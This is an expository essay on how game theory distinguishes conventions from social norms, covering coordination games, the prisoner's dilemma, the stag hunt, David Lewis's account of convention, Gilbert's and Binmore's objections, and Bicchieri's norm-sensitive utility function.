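# Conventions and Social Norms in Game Theory: What Equilibrium Models Explain and What They Assume

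## The games behind the distinction

A convention is a regularity of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it. Examples are driving on the left and accepting gold coins rather than glass beads as payment. A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others both to follow it and to think that people should. Examples are waiting one's turn in a queue and doing one's share of common work. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study both with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Game theorists usually tell the two apart using the idea of an equilibrium, and three small games are enough to explain the distinction.

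### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of players, the choices open to each (their strategies) and each player's ranking of the possible outcomes. A table called a payoff matrix can show all of this for two players with two strategies each. One player picks a row and the other, without knowing that choice, picks a column. The cell where the row and column meet lists the row player's payoff first and the column player's second. A higher number means that the player likes the outcome better.

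A game includes its players' preferences, which need not be about money. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives the example of Sarah and Steven, who each choose to split or to steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, they share it equally; if only one steals, that person takes everything; if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own money, she should steal, since she does better if Steven splits and no worse if he steals. If she ranks the equal split highest, and would rather Steven had the money than nobody, she should split whatever he does. Her preferences change the game even though the sums stay the same. This matters for the study of norms because a rule against stealing might work by changing what Sarah wants. The "underlying game" is the game described by material payoffs alone, before any norm affects what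 people want or expect. The three games below are underlying games.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against a particular choice by the other. A strategy is strictly dominant if it does better than every alternative whatever the other player chooses. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. In symbols, if u₁ and u₂ are the two players' payoffs, the pair (a, b) is a Nash equilibrium when

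u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(x, b) for every strategy x open to the row player, and
u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, y) for every strategy y open to the column player.

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) made this "equilibrium point" the basic ingredient of a theory in which each participant acts independently, without collaboration or communication. The definition can also be read as a test of agreements that players make beforehand but are not bound to keep. Unless such an agreement is a Nash equilibrium, at least one player who expects the other to keep it has an incentive to break it.

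A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. An equilibrium can leave room for a Pareto improvement, and an outcome that leaves no such room may not be an equilibrium. Much of the theory of norms concerns these two cases.

### Driving

Two drivers approach each other on a narrow road. Each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise.

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
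|---|---|---|
| Keep left | **1**, **1** | 0, 0 |
| Keep right | 0, 0 | **1**, **1** |

Bold type marks the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row. A cell with both payoffs in bold is an equilibrium. If the other driver keeps left, keeping left gives a payoff of 1 and keeping right gives 0, so left is the best reply to left. By the same reasoning, right is the best reply to right. Both drivers keeping left is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. In a third equilibrium, each driver tosses a coin to choose a side. Either side then gives an average payoff of ½, so neither driver gains by abandoning the coin, but they fail to match half the time and both would do better with a rule.

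A game like this, with several equilibria and players who each want to match what the others do, is a coordination game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the second game each player can cooperate or defect.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, **5** |
| Defect | **5**, 0 | **1**, **1** |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore strictly dominant for both players, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Yet both would get 3 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. When each player chooses the best strategy for themselves, they reach the only one of the four outcomes that allows a Pareto improvement.

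An agreement does not help the players if it isn't binding. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* gives an example in which two colleagues, Doug and Ed, are tied for a best-worker prize that only one of them can win. Each can work overtime, but if both do, they remain tied, nobody wins and both lose time with their families. They would both be better off agreeing to work normal hours. But if Doug expects Ed to keep the agreement, he can win the prize by breaking it, and if he expects Ed to break it, he does better to break it too. The same is true for Ed. The payoffs in this example are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of the 5, 3, 1 and 0 in the table above, but the ranking is the same, and only the ranking matters for finding the equilibrium of a dilemma played once.

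The dilemma extends to groups. Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, in *Of Social Norms and Sanctioning*, describe a person deciding whether to contribute to a collective good. Let V be the value of the good to that person, c the cost of contributing, and p the proportion of the good that one person can produce alone. The payoffs are then:

| | The others contribute | The others do not |
|---|---|---|
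| Contribute | V − c | pV − c |
| Hold back | V(1 − p) | 0 |

They say this amounts to a prisoner's dilemma when V − c ≤ V(1 − p) and pV − c ≤ 0. Both conditions reduce to pV ≤ c, which means that a contributor's own addition to the good is worth no more to the contributor than it costs. If V = 10, c = 3 and p = 0.1, each person prefers to hold back, getting 9 instead of 7 if the others contribute and 0 instead of −2 if they do not. If everyone holds back, each gets 0 instead of the 7 they would get if everyone contributed. Games in which individually best choices leave everyone worse off than cooperation would are called social dilemmas.

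### The stag hunt

The third game comes from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a deer only if all of them stay at their posts, but a hunter who sees a hare may run after it. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | **4**, **4** | 0, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, 0 | **3**, **3** |

If the other hunter goes for stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. If the other goes for hare, hunting stag yields 0 and hunting hare yields 3. The stag hunt is therefore a coordination game, again with two equilibria: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Unlike the two sides of the road, these equilibria are not equally good, because each hunter gets 4 when both hunt stag and only 3 when both hunt hare.

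Risk keeps hunters from the better equilibrium. Hunting hare yields 3 for certain, while hunting stag yields 4 if the other player also hunts stag and nothing otherwise. If the other hunts stag with probability q, stag has the higher expected payoff only when 4q > 3, or q is above three quarters. The sizes of the payoffs therefore matter here, as well as their order. Skyrms considers a cautious player who thinks the other equally likely to do either. For that player, stag is worth 2 on average, so hare is the better choice. Rational players can still coordinate on stag, but they need some trust to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust would not be enough, because a player who was certain the other would cooperate would still gain by defecting.

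An observer can't always tell which of these games people are playing. For example, Villatoro and colleagues take from Heckathorn a formula for how much of a collective good a group produces, L = 1 − (D/N)^F, where D of the N members hold back and F sets the shape of the curve. In a group of ten, with the value still 10 and the cost still 3, if F = 1 then every contribution adds 1 to what each member receives. This is less than the contribution costs, so the group faces a dilemma. If F = ½, the first contribution adds about 0.5 and the tenth adds about 3.2. Nobody gains by contributing first, but if nine others contribute, the tenth gains by joining them, so universal contribution is an equilibrium. Changing F has turned the dilemma into a ten-person stag hunt, even though the value and cost are the same.

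### One of several equilibria, or none

Game theorists usually distinguish conventions, which select one of several equilibria, from social norms, which support behavior that is not an equilibrium of the underlying game. Driving on the left is a convention because a driver who expects others to keep left has reason enough to do the same. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once is not an equilibrium, since a player who expects the other to cooperate can get 5 instead of 3 by defecting. If people cooperate anyway, they must have some reason other than that expectation.

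Groeber, Schweitzer and Press (2009), in *How groups can foster consensus*, distinguish conventions from norms by whether the best outcome is an equilibrium. Conventions arise where it is one of several equilibria, and norms emerge where it is not an equilibrium. This fits the driving game and the dilemma exactly, but it fits the stag hunt less well. A population that has settled on hare also has a stable regularity based on mutual expectation, even though everyone would be better off if all hunted stag. It seems better to call any of the several equilibria of a coordination game a convention, whether good or bad, which is close to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 definition.

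A conflict of interest does not by itself turn a convention into a norm either. Lahno's *Norms as Equilibria* (2016) discusses Adam and Berta, who want to spend the evening together, but he prefers a wrestling match and she prefers the cinema. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favoured place, 1 for meeting at the other and 0 for an evening alone. The rule "do what the man prefers" is unfair to Berta, but it picks out an equilibrium, because she does best to go to the match if Adam will be there.

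Claims that social norms are equilibria and claims that they are not refer to different games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) states that a social norm "can never be an equilibrium of a mixed-motive game", its term for games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The same article reports that philosophers represent norms as equilibria, and Lahno's title equates the two. Cooperation is not an equilibrium of the underlying dilemma, but it may well be an equilibrium of the game people face when the dilemma recurs, or when, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues, an existing norm has changed what they expect and prefer.

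### Rival vocabularies

Other authors make the same division under other names. Villatoro and colleagues, who write about systems of interacting software agents, call rules that solve coordination problems "coordination norms" or "conventional norms", and rules that solve collective action problems "essential norms". *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) still uses the term "essential norms". *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010) distinguishes self-enforcing coordination norms from cooperation norms, which are not self-enforcing, and adds a class of hybrids of the two.

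Some theorists reject the division. Young (2007), in *Social Norms*, applies "norm" to customary rules of every kind, including which side of the road to drive on, because he thinks responses to violations vary too finely to sort into two categories. But he does not count every equilibrium as a norm. If two people must agree on how to divide a dollar, demands of 43 and 57 cents are in equilibrium, but that split is peculiar to the pair, whereas an equal division is customary and everyone knows it. At the other extreme, *Norms in Law and Economics* reserves the word for regularities backed by people's attitudes and excludes mere conventions, because norms without such attitudes would not be a subject distinct from game theory. Modellers who simulate how behaviour spreads often don't distinguish the two. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024)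 and *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) both treat "norm" and "convention" as interchangeable.

Part of the trouble is that writers use two criteria, the structure of the underlying game and what people think of those who break the rule. The two often agree, but Young is right that there are gradations, since other motorists regard someone who drives on the wrong side as more than imprudent. Even Villatoro and colleagues, who set out to clarify the vocabulary, include sanctions in their general definition of a social norm and then describe conventional norms as emerging without any threat of punishment. People can disapprove of those who break a convention, but the convention would still be an equilibrium without that disapproval, whereas cooperation in the one-shot dilemma would not.

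### What a rule is, why it lasts and how it began

Classifying a rule by its underlying game identifies what kind of rule it is, but does not explain why it lasts or how it came to exist. The literature often conflates these questions, most easily by treating a rule's usefulness as its explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the purpose a norm serves is usually not the reason it emerged, and that many norms persist although they are inefficient and widely unpopular. The benefit to both players of cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to explain a norm of cooperation.

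Equilibrium analysis is best at explaining why conventions persist. The driving matrix explains why nobody switches once everybody keeps left, but not why a country came to drive on the left, since the right-hand equilibrium has identical payoffs. Lahno accordingly treats being an equilibrium as necessary for a norm to be effective, but not as determining which norms will take hold or how. Groeber and colleagues similarly object that game theory focuses more on how a rule affects outcomes than on how it emerges, and they turned to a different kind of model for that reason.

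The gap is widest in the stag hunt, where everyone can know which equilibrium is better and still be stuck in the worse one. For hare hunters to become stag hunters, each must change their beliefs about what the others will do. Skyrms observes that game theory based on rational choice does not explain what would cause that change.

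## Conventions: how a coordination equilibrium sustains itself

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) sets out what drivers must do, want and expect for a rule such as keeping left to sustain itself. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis was answering an argument about language by W. V. Quine and Morton White. Words seem to have their meanings by convention, but nobody remembers agreeing to them, and people could not have made the first such agreement without already having a language. Lewis replied that a convention does not need an agreement. He took the idea from David Hume, whose example was two men who row a boat in rhythm without having promised each other anything, and made it precise using the economist Thomas Schelling's work on coordination games.

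### Lewis's conditions

Lewis begins with the coordination equilibrium, a kind of Nash equilibrium in which no player would have done better if any one person, whether that player or someone else, had acted differently. When two drivers both keep left, for example, neither wishes the other had kept right. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination equilibrium, because each player would have got 5 instead of 1 if the other had cooperated. Lewis defines a coordination problem as a situation in which people's interests mostly coincide and there are at least two strict coordination equilibria, meaning that anyone who deviated alone would do worse.

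A convention is a regularity in how people deal with a coordination problem that keeps recurring. Lewis's final definition leaves room for exceptions. By that definition, keeping left is a convention if the following hold in almost every encounter between drivers:

1. Almost every driver keeps left.
2. Almost every driver expects nearly all the others to keep left.
3. Drivers have roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of left and right.
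4. Given that nearly all drivers keep left, almost every driver wants any further driver to keep left too.
5. Drivers would have the same kind of preference for keeping right if nearly all of them kept right, and nobody can do both at once.
6. All of this is common knowledge among drivers.

The first condition separates a convention from a rule that is stated but not followed. The third excludes serious conflicts of interest, though Lewis allows small ones. In one of his examples, two people care a little about where they meet and much more about meeting at all. Their payoffs from the same outcome differ by at most 0.5, while payoffs from different outcomes differ by as much as 1.5.

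The second and fourth conditions together make a convention self-enforcing. A driver who expects oncoming cars to keep left, and who prefers to do as they do, has a reason to keep left whether or not the police are watching. By keeping left, the driver also gives others more reason to expect it. In Lewis's revised definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, the belief that others conform must give each person a reason to conform.

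The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary by requiring an alternative. Everybody breathes, but breathing is not a convention, because there is no alternative to it. Drivers who keep left could have settled on the right instead, so their practice meets the condition.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without the sixth condition, Lewis's definition could include a case where all drivers keep left, but each thinks the others do so from blind habit and would continue whatever anyone else did. Everyone would then be conforming because of a mistake about everyone else, and Lewis does not want to count that as a convention.

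As in the stag hunt, how confident people must be that others will conform depends on the payoffs. Lewis describes a game in which the first option yields 3 if the other player also chooses it and −26 otherwise, while the second yields 0 if the other player chooses the first and 1 otherwise. If q is the probability that the other player chooses the first option, that option is better only when 3q − 26(1 − q) > 1 − q, which means q must be above 0.9. Sometimes people can't be confident enough to conform. In one example, a millionaire offers to share his fortune equally among a thousand men if every one of them sends him $10, but will keep whatever he receives if even one does not. Lewis says he would keep his $10.

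### Where matching expectations come from

Suppose two people want to meet but cannot communicate. Each will go wherever the other is likely to go, and can try to predict where that is by reasoning as the other would. That means working out what the other expects, which depends on what the other thinks they expect. Such expectations can support one another through any number of levels without singling out one of several equally good meeting places, so something besides the payoffs must do that. Grimalda (2001), in *A Survey on the Nature, Reasons for Compliance and Emergence*, lists the candidates that Lewis considers: an agreement, salience and precedent.

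An option is salient if people notice that it stands out from the rest and expect each other to notice. Schelling asked people when and where they would go to meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports that most of them chose noon at Grand Central Station. Another hour or station would have worked just as well if both friends had chosen it. An option can be salient without being better than the others, and Lewis remarks that it could even be "uniquely bad". Salience also depends on who is choosing, since Grand Central would not stand out to people who had never heard of it.

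Precedent is a kind of salience that comes from past success. If two people happen to meet somewhere today and face the same problem tomorrow, both are likely to go back to the same place, and each further success makes that place stand out more. Lewis therefore uses salience both to help explain how a convention starts and to explain why people keep conforming once they have long done so.

Lewis also uses precedent to explain how people could have common knowledge without thinking through infinitely many steps. Let A be the fact that drivers in this country have long kept left, and let X be the claim that they will keep left today. A is a basis for common knowledge of X if:

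- every driver has reason to believe A;
- A indicates to every driver that every driver has reason to believe A; and
- A indicates to every driver that X.

Each driver then has reason to believe that the others will keep left and that they know the same history. If the others draw the same conclusion from it, they too have reason to believe that drivers will keep left, and repeating this step produces any number of further levels of reasons to believe. As Grimalda points out, these are only reasons. To form the corresponding expectations, drivers must also be rational enough to follow the reasons and must believe that the others are too.

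### Gilbert's objection

In *Rationality and Salience* (1989), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that salience by itself gives a fully rational person no reason to act. Her fully rational person is the ideal player of game theory, who reasons without mistakes, uses all the available information, acts on the balance of reasons and aims for the outcome they rank highest. She assumes that the players have common knowledge of their rationality and preferences.

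In her example, a kidnapper holds two strangers, Sally and Joe, in separate cells and gives each a board with a red, a blue, a yellow and a purple button. They go free if both press the same colour and die otherwise. Over a loudspeaker, they both hear a radio item about the President's birthday party, where the tablecloths, the waiters' jackets and all the food will be red. Red now stands out to both of them, and each knows that it stands out to the other.

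Most people would press red, but Gilbert asks whether Sally can work out that she should. Each should press red if the other will, so when Sally tries to reconstruct Joe's reasoning, she finds that he faces the same question, and nothing in the situation answers it for either of them. Assigning probabilities does not help, because she has no more reason to expect Joe to press red than blue. Knowing that people tend to choose whatever stands out would give her a reason, but that is a fact about human behaviour, which she cannot deduce from rationality and salience. In another version, the radio announces that Sally and Joe both have a phobia of red and will avoid it no matter what. Red then stands out even more, because neither of them will choose it.

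Gilbert considers two ways of resisting this conclusion. Jane Heal had argued that Sally and Joe each have good reason to choose the salient colour because it is the only way to coordinate, or at least the most reliable. Gilbert answers that they would coordinate just as well if they both pressed blue. David Gauthier had suggested that players simplify the problem to a choice between the salient option and a random one. With four buttons, they are certain to match if both choose red and have one chance in four if either chooses at random, so red is never worse and may be better. But Sally gains by simplifying the problem only if Joe simplifies it too, and she has no more reason to expect that than to expect him to press red.

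Gilbert's argument counts more against some of Lewis's followers than against Lewis, whom she reads as agreeing that salience alone provides no reason to choose an option. Lewis suggested that people might choose the salient option "as a last resort", or might merely believe that others do. In the second case, everyone could press red for a good reason, each mistakenly thinking that only the others were acting on impulse. Gilbert finds it more plausible that people do feel drawn to what stands out, see no reason to resist, and may come to mistake the impulse for a requirement of reason. She accepts that salience helps people coordinate but denies that their rationality explains why.

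### Shared standards of inference

One obvious reply is that people can learn from experience what others will do, so they do not have to deduce it. Gilbert has argued that a successful precedent fares no better than other kinds of salience, since Joe's having pressed red yesterday does not imply that he will press it today. In *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003), Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden find material for an answer in Lewis's own theory. They argue that the game theorists who later formalised common knowledge, working independently of Lewis, missed what was distinctive in his version, which describes how people reason, including by induction, as well as what they know.

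On this reconstruction, a history of keeping left can give drivers common knowledge only if they share inductive standards. Each driver must treat the same features of the past as a guide to the future, and have reason to think that the others do the same. The history then gives every driver a reason to expect that people will keep left, and a reason to think that others expect it too.

This is a substantial assumption, because any record of the past fits more than one pattern. Sweden drove on the left until September 1967, then switched to the right. Until that month, Swedish drivers' behaviour fitted both "keep left" and "keep left until September 1967, then keep right". They could follow the second rule because their government had announced it. Without an announcement, people will extend a record in the same way only if the same patterns strike them as natural. In *Salience, inductive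 reasoning and the emergence of conventions*, Sugden concludes that conventions cannot emerge spontaneously without shared conceptions of salience, and argues that letting such conceptions guide one's inferences is rational in a practical sense.

Cubitt and Sugden thus give Sally the kind of premise that Gilbert did not allow her. Gilbert could accept this and still say that the premise comes from psychology or culture, because game theory's definition of a rational player does not imply that two such players will find the same patterns natural. The reconstruction explains how people with a common background can keep a convention going, but not how they came to have that background.

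### Coordination without common knowledge

Ken Binmore argues in *Do Conventions Need to Be Common Knowledge?* (2008) that Lewis's sixth condition, which requires common knowledge, is a mistake. In Robert Aumann's formal theory of knowledge, a fact can become common knowledge only if it follows from a public event, one that cannot happen without everybody knowing that it has happened. Eye contact between two people is an example. Binmore doubts that such events ever occur in large populations. If he is right, the French language, the value of gold and driving on the right are not conventions by Lewis's definition.

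A defender of Lewis might say that people cannot coordinate without common knowledge, however hard it is to obtain. Ariel Rubinstein's Email Game of 1989 seems to support this. Bob learns of an opportunity that he and Alice can exploit only if both act. In Binmore's version, acting is worthwhile only if the other person is more than two-thirds likely to act too. Bob's computer sends Alice a message, her computer automatically confirms that it arrived, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

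If Alice hears nothing, she does nothing. If Bob receives no confirmation, either his message or Alice's reply was lost. The first is more likely, because her reply could be lost only if his message had arrived. Bob therefore thinks that Alice has probably heard nothing and will do nothing, so he does nothing either. When Alice receives a message but gets no answer to her reply, she reasons in the same way about Bob. The same argument applies at every later stage, so neither acts even after a hundred messages.

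Binmore and Larry Samuelson showed in 2001 that this result depends on the automatic replies. If Alice and Bob can choose whether to confirm a message, the game has many equilibria in which they act together. In the simplest one, Bob proposes acting, Alice says OK and both act, much as friends arrange to meet for coffee. They still lack common knowledge of the plan, because Alice never learns whether her reply arrived.

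Binmore explains conventions by adaptation. Biological or cultural trial and error can bring a population to an equilibrium and keep it there without anyone reasoning about anyone else. Young birds of some species learn their songs from older birds, and the songs help determine which birds mate, but the birds do not know this. Binmore and colleagues ran an experiment in which groups of people bargained over money in a game with many equilibria. The subjects first played ten rounds against robots that steered each group towards one of four outcomes, then thirty rounds against one another. Every group ended at an exact equilibrium, though not all at the same one, and people tended to describe their own group's outcome as fair. Binmore notes that the subjects had no opportunity to acquire common knowledge. However, the robots gave each group a shared precedent, so the experiment is better evidence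 that conventions can settle and persist without common knowledge than that they can start without salience.

Whether Binmore's theorem about public events refutes Lewis depends on what Lewis meant by common knowledge. According to Cubitt and Sugden, Lewis's notion, which he builds from reasons to believe, is radically different from Aumann's, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Peter Vanderschraaf and Giacomo Sillari play down the difference. Drivers can have reason to believe that other drivers have seen the same traffic without all having witnessed the same event. But the birdsong example counts against either notion as a general requirement, since birds coordinate and presumably have no such reasons.

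### Which conditions later writers relaxed

Philosophers have challenged nearly every part of Lewis's definition. Ruth Millikan, Wayne Davis and Gilbert think it requires too much conformity. Gilbert's example is a social circle with a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, although few of its members still send them. This may only show that people use the word "convention" loosely, because a widely neglected rule that people still think they ought to follow looks more like a social norm. A better argument is that the incentive to conform does not depend on near-universal conformity. In the driving game, keeping left is the best reply as soon as more than half of the other drivers do it. *Norms and Conventions* (Southwood and Eriksson, 2011) accordingly requires only that people generally conform, generally expect others to, and generally want to conform if others do,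 and that these attitudes help to explain the behaviour.

They also drop the requirement of similar preferences, so Adam and Berta can have a convention of going to the wrestling even though she would prefer a convention of going to the cinema.

Sugden goes further and drops the requirement that people want others to conform. Suppose two people want the same object, each can fight or yield, and each would lose more in a fight than the object is worth. If the possessor fights and the other yields, neither can gain by acting differently. But the one who yields would prefer the possessor to yield, so this is not a coordination equilibrium. The opposite rule, under which the possessor yields, would be just as stable, so the existing rule is arbitrary in the way Lewis wanted. Some theorists treat such a rule as a correlated equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action based on a shared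 signal, here possession.

The stag hunt is a problem for the fourth and fifth conditions. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other hunter does, and so doesn't prefer that the other hunt hare too. Hunting hare therefore fails the fourth condition and is not a convention. That leaves hunting stag without a conventional alternative, so it fails the fifth condition, even though Lewis includes the stag hunt among his examples of coordination problems. Seumas Miller finds it natural to call hunting stag a convention, and concludes that a convention does not need a conventional alternative. A smaller change would be to weaken the fourth condition, requiring only that nobody would be better off if someone else deviated. Both equilibria of the stag hunt meet this weaker condition.

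Tyler Burge accepts that a convention must have an alternative but denies that people must know of one. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe on religious grounds that theirs is the only possible language. He argues that their language is still conventional, because they speak it by historical accident and could have learned a different one with similar effort. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree, which depends on how likely a solution was to emerge and how likely it is to last. *Convention for One Thought* argues that even one person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves.

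## Social norms: rules whose outcome is not an equilibrium of the underlying game

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the expectation that others will cooperate is not enough to support a norm of cooperation. Some theorists explain the additional support by the norm's benefit to the group, and Cristina Bicchieri by what people believe others expect of them.

### The demand for norms

In *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that situations like the prisoner's dilemma call for norms, because a norm backed by sanctions would let the players do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that a norm which solves such a problem "is generated by it". In 1990 the sociologist James Coleman made a similar argument about externalities, which are uncompensated harms or benefits that an activity brings to other people. A norm deals with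 them by attaching sanctions or rewards to the activity.

The earlier example of a collective good shows how large the demand for a norm can be. In a group of ten, each contribution costs the contributor 3 and brings 1 to every member. If one person doesn't contribute while the others do, that person gains 2, but the other nine lose 1 each, or 9 in total. Those nine would benefit from any rule that made the person contribute, as long as enforcing it cost them less than 9.

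The economist George Akerlof similarly explained sharecropping in 1976 as a custom that exists because it is efficient. A fixed wage would leave the risk of a bad harvest with the landlord, who is richer than the worker and can bear it more easily, but it would give the worker no reason to do more than the minimum. A share of the crop gives the worker a reason to do more, so production rises.

However, a group does not always have the rules it needs. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, remarks that if knowing the benefits of cooperation were reason enough to cooperate, there would be no free riders. Sanctions do not solve the problem, because somebody has to take on the burden of imposing them.

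The social theorist Jon Elster made the more general objection in 1989 that a norm's purpose is usually not its origin. Explaining a norm by its function means explaining it by one of its effects, which requires some process that leads from the effect back to the norm. For example, groups with a useful norm might outlast groups without it, or other groups might copy them. But this is a historical claim, and a payoff matrix provides no evidence for it. If norms survived because they were efficient, one would also expect harmful ones to disappear quickly, yet corruption can persist even when it brings a society to the brink of collapse.

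Bicchieri allows that a norm's function can help explain why it lasts. Trust would be impossible if nobody reciprocated, and people who recognise this may support a norm of reciprocity. But they must share the belief that the norm is valuable, since a benefit that nobody notices gives nobody a reason to conform. She also doubts that the benefit to society explains why individuals began to reciprocate. They may have used different strategies, some punishing ingratitude mildly and others harshly, and each person could have adopted one because it benefited them in the long run.

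### What makes a rule a social norm

Bicchieri set out her own account in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). As Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate it, a rule is a social norm for a person who meets two conditions:

1. The person is aware of being in a situation to which the rule applies.
2. The person prefers to follow the rule in that situation if they believe that sufficiently many others follow it, and that sufficiently many others think they ought to follow it.

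In the second condition, the first belief is an empirical expectation and the second is a normative expectation. People may also expect punishment for breaking the rule, but the definition does not require this. A group follows the norm when its members meet these conditions and their expectations are correct. The threshold for "sufficiently many" varies between people, since one person may conform only if nearly everyone else does, while another needs only a majority.

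The conditional preference separates social norms from several other kinds of regularity. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect others to, so brushing is only a shared habit. The empirical expectation alone is enough for people to follow a convention. A moral norm, as Bicchieri uses the term, is unconditional. In her example, "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few people would accept "all the other soldiers did it" as an excuse for murdering prisoners.

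A normative expectation is a belief about other people's opinions, which may differ from one's own. Most members of a group can dislike a norm but keep following it because each thinks the others approve, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. People can make this mistake even when they have personal evidence against it. In a study Robyn Dawes reported in 1972, all the landlords interviewed said they would let a flat to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would. Publishing people's true opinions may not be enough to end an unpopular norm. Bicchieri argues that people must also believe the information and be confident that others will change their behaviour, because otherwise the first to stop conforming risks punishment.

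Because the preference is conditional, a norm can exist without anyone visibly obeying it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull described starving Ik hunter-gatherers who hunted alone and avoided receiving gifts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a sign that norms of sharing and reciprocity still existed, because people who recognised no such norms would have had no need to avoid situations where those norms applied.

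The account leaves open why people who conform care what others think. They may fear punishment, want to please, or think others are entitled to expect conformity. Lahno objects that normative expectations, despite their name, are ordinary factual beliefs about what other people think. I can believe that my neighbours think I ought to do something without feeling any obligation to do it. The theory can represent a sense of obligation as a preference, but it would represent a fear of gossip the same way.

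### How a norm changes the game

Bicchieri argues that an existing norm turns a dilemma into a coordination game by changing what the players prefer. She proposes a utility function to represent this, which applies when people have the required expectations. In words, it is

Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢ × (the largest loss that breaking the norm causes any other player).

Here πᵢ is player i's material payoff, and kᵢ ≥ 0 is the player's sensitivity to the norm. The loss is how much less another player gets than they would have if the violator had obeyed. If nobody breaks the norm, utility equals the material payoff.

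Bicchieri and Sontuoso formally describe a norm as a mapping from what the other players do to what a player ought to do. The mapping need not cover everything the others might do. For instance, the norm "cooperate if the other cooperates" requires nothing of a player whose partner defects, so two players who both defect have not broken it.

Suppose that both players in the prisoner's dilemma have the same sensitivity k. If one defects while the other cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 instead of 3, which is a loss of 3. The game becomes:

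| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | −3k, 5 − 3k |
| Defect | 5 − 3k, −3k | 1, 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator now yields 5 − 3k. Cooperation is a best reply to cooperation when 3 ≥ 5 − 3k, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when k is at least 2/3. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however large k is, since a player who cooperates with a defector gets −3k instead of 1. If the players differ in their sensitivity k, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if both values are at least 2/3.

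Lahno works through the case where k = 1, in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −3. He points out that the resulting game is a stag hunt, so the players still have to select between two equilibria. The norm can help with this too, because it prescribes cooperation for both players.

Bicchieri also describes the change using only the order of the outcomes. A player ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and finally cooperating with a defector. This ranking requires a higher sensitivity k than the mutual-cooperation equilibrium does, because a player prefers mutual defection to exploiting a cooperator only if 5 − 3k < 1, or k > 4/3. Players with k between 2/3 and 4/3 still prefer exploiting a cooperator to mutual defection, but they prefer mutual cooperation to both.

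The 2/3 is the gain from breaking the norm, 2, divided by the other player's loss, 3. The function counts only the largest individual loss, which matters in larger groups. In the group of ten, someone who holds back also gains 2 but costs each of the others only 1, so universal contribution is an equilibrium only if k is at least 2. In 2015 Bicchieri and Sontuoso proposed a version that adds up the losses, comparing what each of the other players gets with what that player expected. If all nine expected everyone to contribute, their losses add up to 9 and the required k falls to 2/9. For a tax evader who takes a penny from each of a million people, the first version counts a loss of one penny and the second a loss of £10,000.

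A norm can create a coordination game even if it solves no social dilemma. Bicchieri gives the example of honour killing, in which families murder a relative, usually a woman, whom they believe to have dishonoured them. She argues that this norm arises neither from a social dilemma nor from a need to choose among equally good codes. But once it is in force, a family that refuses to kill faces ridicule and ostracism. In her payoff matrix, a family does worst if it alone abandons the code, and everyone does best if all abandon it. Universal obedience and universal abandonment are both equilibria, so the norm can last even though everyone would be better off without it.

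### Doubt about the other player

A player may know that a norm exists without knowing whether a particular stranger follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy represents this as uncertainty about which game the two are playing. The stranger follows the norm with probability p, in which case they are in the coordination game. Otherwise they are in the original prisoner's dilemma, where the stranger will defect.

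Suppose that a stranger who follows the norm will cooperate. Cooperating then yields 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, while defecting yields 5 − 3k with probability p and 1 otherwise. Cooperation is the better choice when

3p > (5 − 3k)p + (1 − p), or p > 1/(3k − 1),

provided that k is above 2/3. If k = 1, a player should cooperate if the stranger is more than 50% likely to follow the norm.

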